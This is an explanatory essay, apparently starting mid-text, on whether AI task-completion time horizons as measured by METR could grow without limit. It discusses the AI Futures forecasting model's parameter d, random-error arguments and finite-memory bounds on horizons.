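Such returns can take a very long time. Suppose 100 gas molecules all start in the left half of a box and rearrange themselves at random a billion times a second. They will all be in the left half again after about 4 × 10^13 years on average. A litre of air has more than 10^22 molecules, and they would take far longer to all return close to their original positions and speeds.

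The theorem doesn't apply to a universe that expands forever, because the particles can keep spreading out and the volume of possible states is infinite. Whether the theorem applies is less clear if there is a cosmological constant, because the region an observer can ever see then has finite entropy. In 2002, Leonard Susskind and others argued that this region should behave like a closed system and eventually return close to any earlier state, after roughly 10^(10^122) years. Physicists disagree about whether the region behaves this way.

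### Agents for a finite universe

If the universe is finite, we may not need infinite sets to describe intelligent agents. Hibbard's *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe* takes Lloyd's 10^120 bits as the most any agent and its surroundings can contain. Hibbard's agents choose from finitely many actions, receive finitely many kinds of observation and run for at most T steps. They model the world with programs with limited memory, so it is always possible to decide whether a program halts. They can also avoid the limits Gödel proved for theories of arithmetic, because in principle they can settle any question about a finite world by checking every case.

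This would rarely help in practice. Even 399 bits have more states than the universe could have gone through one by one, and an agent inside the universe would never have enough memory to run the step-counting test on the universe. Yudkowsky suggests treating finite computations too large for our universe much like computations that need an infinite machine, since nobody can carry out either. Hibbard himself thinks that inaccurate models of the world and too little memory and speed to reason in real time are more serious problems for agents than logic.

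Hibbard also considers how an agent with limited memory could decide whether to acquire more. It can record how its results changed when it gained resources in the past and use the pattern to predict the benefit of gaining more. It can't simulate its future self, because that would take resources it doesn't have yet. He gives the example of chess programs. Their ratings rise fairly predictably with the number of moves they look ahead, so a programmer can estimate how well a stronger program will play before building it.

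## The dispute over infinite time horizons for AI

The LessWrong commenter who raised the 2^B bound was replying to a claim that people have an infinite time horizon. Kwa and colleagues make a similar claim about AI in METR's paper on time horizons. They argue that if an artificial general intelligence (AGI) can complete every task that expert humans can, with a success rate of at least X%, then its X% horizon is infinite. The AGI wouldn't have to be arbitrarily capable, because the scale doesn't include tasks that no person can do.

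If someone builds an AI with an infinite time horizon, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially, because a horizon that doubles every seven months is still finite on any given date. Kwa and colleagues expect it to go to infinity on the day AGI is deployed. They don't say how gradual the change would be, so the horizon could double at a steady pace until the day before and then jump.

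METR's formula, p = σ((log h − log t) · β), can describe an AI that succeeds 90% of the time at every task length only if β shrinks to zero while h grows without limit. The product β · log h must also approach 2.2, because σ(2.2) is about 0.9. An AI with an infinite horizon would therefore have a flat success curve.

The data in the paper, which end in 2025, show no sign of this. Kwa and colleagues found that an exponential curve fitted the horizons of 12 leading models well, while a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity on a particular date, fitted badly. A double exponential would fit at least as well as an ordinary one, but they thought that with so few models the extra parameters would mostly fit noise.

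### What METR has measured

Between 2019 and 2025, AI time horizons doubled about every 207 days. Growth may have been faster from 2024, and forecasters now often use a doubling time of four months. By February 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, but Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had too few failures to put a firm upper limit on its horizon. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

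On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports new results on AI research skills. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. These weaknesses matter for the infinite-horizon argument, which assumes an AI that can do every kind of task that experts can.

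In January 2026, METR published a list of caveats by one of the paper's main authors. He thinks there is a good argument that AGI would have an infinite horizon, but he warns against reading much into horizons of months or years. METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months involve working with others. A three-year horizon could be taken to mean that an AI might be able to replace someone on a three-year project with normal feedback from a manager, or that it might be able to do the whole job alone. Neither interpretation is right, because METR had no tasks in which the AI talks to a person over several rounds.

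Horizons also depend heavily on the kind of work. METR found that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which the AI has to use a computer by looking at the screen. Very high success rates are hard to measure. To estimate a 99% horizon, METR would need about 300 very different tasks for each range of lengths. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

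In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), the writer Ramez Naam compared such estimates with data on AI companies' own research tasks. He found 80% horizons of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's tasks were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so it would delay long horizons by only 20 months if each doubling took four months. Slower growth would delay them far more, and Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, halving a model's horizon delays the first one-month horizon by 0.6 years, while doubling the time per doubling delays it by 4.8 years.

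### The parameter d in the AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, uses METR's horizons to predict when AI will be able to replace all the programmers at an AI company. It calls such a system an Automated Coder. In its *AI Futures Model* (2025), the horizon depends on "effective compute", the computing power used for training multiplied by gains in efficiency. The forecasters prefer this to calendar time because spending on chips and researchers can't keep growing at its present rate, and because AI may speed up its own development.

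A parameter called d sets how much harder or easier each doubling of the horizon is than the last. If the first doubling takes an amount g of progress, measured in orders of magnitude of effective compute, the second takes d · g, the third d² · g, and so on. When d is less than 1, infinitely many doublings take only a finite amount of progress:

g + d·g + d²·g + … = g / (1 − d)

With d = 0.92, the model's default, the horizon becomes infinite after 12.5 times as much progress as the first doubling took. With d = 0.99, it takes 100 times as much. When d is 1, growth is exponential and the horizon never becomes infinite. Growth is slower than exponential when d is more than 1.

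Small changes in d move the forecasts by years. Raising it from 0.92 to 1 in the default settings moves the arrival of superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at nearly all mental work) from July 2034 to after 2045. METR notes in its caveats that d can move the first Automated Coder between 2028 and 2050. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, found that switching to an exponential trend moved his forecast for the Automated Coder five years later, to 2034. When he also assumed that horizons would keep doubling every four months, the forecast was 2030.

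Eli Lifland, another of the forecasters, explained his choice of d in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast episode published in August 2026. He gives a 90% chance that growth is faster than exponential, up from 45% in the group's first model, from 2025. His main reason is METR's argument. He expects that some AI will eventually beat the best human at almost every task, so its success rate will be close to 100% at every task length. He thinks it would be strange for the trend to stay exponential until then and suddenly jump, so he expects it to bend upwards beforehand.

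Lifland also thinks that going from 100-year to 500-year tasks takes fewer new skills than going from one minute to five. An AI that can work for 100 years must already be good at making plans and noticing its mistakes, and those skills would help it just as much on a longer task. To set d, he wrote down how hard he thought various jumps would be, without seeing what his answers implied. He then chose a value that roughly matched those answers, giving a little weight to how well it fitted past data.

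The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, asked whether someone with different intuitions could just as reasonably expect infinite horizons in 2045 as in 2027. Lifland replied that forecasts will have to rely on intuition until people agree on a trend to extrapolate. He also said that success curves should get flatter as AI improves at long tasks, but this didn't seem to be happening yet.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same difficulty. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but elsewhere each doubling added a nearly constant amount. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If Lifland is right, difficulty should also level off for very long tasks, but these data show no second flat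 stretch.

Faster progress in calendar time doesn't show that d is below 1. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and that AI's help with research caused most of the acceleration. In the AI Futures model, such help makes effective compute grow faster, so the horizon would speed up even if every doubling were equally hard. Kokotajlo suggests that growth has also been faster since 2024 because companies rapidly increased the amount of reinforcement learning in training, which they can't keep doing at the same pace.

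### Random errors on very long tasks

An AI could be cleverer than any person and still have a finite horizon if its random errors accumulate. Suppose that in each hour of a task, measured in human time, it makes an error it can't recover from with probability ε. It then completes a task of t hours with probability

(1 − ε)^t

which falls towards zero as t grows. The 50% horizon is about 0.69/ε hours, or 69 hours if ε is 1%. Each time developers halve ε, the horizon doubles, but it becomes infinite only if ε is exactly zero. Steady progress against errors would then produce the exponential trend that METR sees, without any later rush to infinity.

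METR's longer tasks have more steps and are also harder, so it is hard to tell whether models are held back by the errors that extra steps allow or by the difficulty of the work. One three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script (a file of commands for the computer). An eight-hour task is to make a trading program run 30 times as fast, which means writing special code for a graphics processor.

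Errors that occur at the same rate on every task can't be the whole explanation. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR runs each task six times, and it reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. With one constant error rate, only about 3% to 7% of these tasks should have had the same result every time, but about two-thirds did. So tasks of similar length differ a lot in difficulty for the model.

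An AI could also have an infinite horizon without being perfect. If its hourly chance of an unrecoverable error shrinks fast enough, as the chance of leaving a loop did in the section on language models, it can have an even chance of never making one, however long the task. Where the right answer is always the most likely one, an AI could achieve this by voting among several answers at every step, as in the million-step Tower of Hanoi, and requiring the winning answer to lead by slightly more votes as the task goes on.

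An AI that kept lowering its error rate would need more and more memory to keep track of its progress. An AI with a fixed number of states can't do this forever. If every state carries some risk of an unrecoverable error, the AI's error rate can never fall below the smallest of those risks. The random-error argument therefore holds for a machine with fixed memory, even one that flips coins and so never has to repeat itself.

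People make unrecoverable errors too, so the AI might still be the better choice for every task. The AI Futures Project defines a model's horizon as the task length beyond which you would be better off hiring a person. Suppose a person has a 1% chance of ruining a project in each hour and an AI has a 0.5% chance. On a 1,000-hour project, the person succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts and the AI about once in 150. The AI is the better choice at any length, so its horizon is infinite by this definition. By METR's definition, its 50% horizon is only 138 hours. Kwa and colleagues' argument doesn't apply to this AI because it doesn't complete the longer tasks often enough.

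### Tasks that almost nobody finishes

Filan pointed out that timing only the people who succeed, as METR usually does, can give odd results. Suppose one person in 10,000 can do a kind of task, and takes an hour. An AI that succeeds 30% of the time is far more reliable than people, but its 50% horizon is less than an hour. For tasks that would take centuries, nobody has succeeded, so there are no times to measure.

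Lifland would rather pick one suitable person per task and assume that they eventually finish, because with unlimited time they could try every possible strategy. But a person with finite memory might try every strategy they can remember and still fail, because the strategies that work could all be too long for them to remember.

Joining short tasks together doesn't solve the problem of measuring very long time horizons. METR wouldn't count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could do one each. A long task has to be something like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem and you need to know what you have already tried. Real projects on that scale usually involve many people, so it is unclear whose time to measure. Kokotajlo also worries that if METR gives up measuring very long horizons, forecasters may be unable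 to tell whether they are going to infinity or still growing exponentially.

If an immortal graduate had 1,000 years to solve a problem, a fair comparison would allow 100 years for an AI that works ten times as fast. At 100 tokens a second, the AI would write about 300 billion tokens in that time, enough to fill a million-token context window more than 300,000 times. Like the graduate, it would also need somewhere to keep its notes. If we stopped the AI after one window, we would learn little from its failure about what it could have done in 100 years.

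Lifland's group counts a success only if the AI is at least as efficient as a person. METR limits its agents' time and tokens, and checks whether they had enough tokens. These limits are a practical detail for tasks of a few hours, but they could determine whether an agent succeeds at a task of 1,000 years.

### Human time and machine steps

The simplest objection to an infinite horizon is that an AI is a finite system, so its horizon must be finite. The 2^B bound supports this only indirectly, because it limits machine steps and not human time. To convert one into the other, let r be the number of steps the machine takes for each second a person would need. A closed deterministic machine with B bits can then complete only tasks that take people less than

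2^B / r seconds

But r isn't constant. METR says that AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. For example, they often write a program in one go and look up fewer things. A better method can make a much bigger difference. Someone who adds up all the whole numbers from 1 to a trillion, one per second, needs about 32,000 years. A machine that uses the formula n(n + 1)/2 needs three arithmetic operations. For this task, r is far below one step per second, so 2^B steps correspond to far more human time than they seem to.

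A closed machine still has a finite horizon, whatever its method. The description of the task has to be in its memory at the start, so B bits allow at most 2^B different tasks. Each of these that people can finish takes them a finite time, and the longest of those times is the upper limit on the machine's horizon. We can't calculate this limit from B alone, because it also depends on which tasks the memory can describe and how long people take to do them.

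### Replacing infinity with a finite limit

To see whether the bound matters to forecasts, suppose the machine takes one step per second of human time. A 400-bit memory then limits it to tasks of about 2^400 seconds. Although 400 bits is a very small memory, the universe hasn't had time to take even a 399-bit machine through all its states, as the previous section explained.

Suppose also that the horizon is now 16 hours, or about 2^15.8 seconds. It must double 384.2 times to reach the limit. At four months per doubling, this takes 128 years, so the limit would not change an exponential forecast for the next few decades.

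A simplified version of the AI Futures model that uses calendar time instead of effective compute gives a different date but the same conclusion. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 0.92 times as long as the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 4/(1 − 0.92) = 50 months. After n doublings, the time left is 50 × 0.92^n months. The horizon reaches 2^400 seconds after 384.2 doublings, so replacing infinity with that limit moves the forecast date by only about 1.6 microseconds.

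The table gives the same calculation for other memories. The last two columns show how long before infinity the horizon reaches the limit.

| Memory in bits | Time to reach the limit, d = 1 | Gap before infinity, d = 0.92 | Gap before infinity, d = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 16 years | 27 days | 21 years |
| 128 | 37 years | 3 hours | 11 years |
| 400 | 128 years | 1.6 microseconds | 8 months |
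| 16.6 million | 5.5 million years | under 10^−600,000 seconds | under 10^−72,000 seconds |

With d = 0.99, the horizon takes 33 years to become infinite, and a 400-bit limit would change the date by months. But for a memory of 16.6 million bits, the size of the million-token window in the section on language models, the gap is negligible with either value of d. The assumption of one step per second also makes little difference. If the machine took a trillion steps for each second of human time, its limit would be 40 doublings lower, and the gap for 400 bits and d = 0.92 would grow to about 45 microseconds.

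The forecasters disagree about things that matter far more. Kokotajlo doesn't know whether an Automated Coder needs a horizon of one month or 100 years. In the simplified model with d = 0.92, the horizon reaches one working month after about 12 months and 100 working years after about 34 months, so the choice of required horizon changes the Automated Coder's forecast date by almost two years. With exponential growth, it changes the date by more than three years.

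The simplified model also stops being believable long before any of these limits. When the horizon reaches 400 trillion years, it is doubling more than once a day, and the doublings soon take less than a second. No company could train and test a new model that quickly. The forecasters use the curve only to estimate when AI will be able to do any task they would give a person, and a horizon of 2^400 seconds serves that purpose as well as an infinite one. "Infinite" is therefore a convenient shorthand in the model, although no machine with finite memory could complete tasks of every length.
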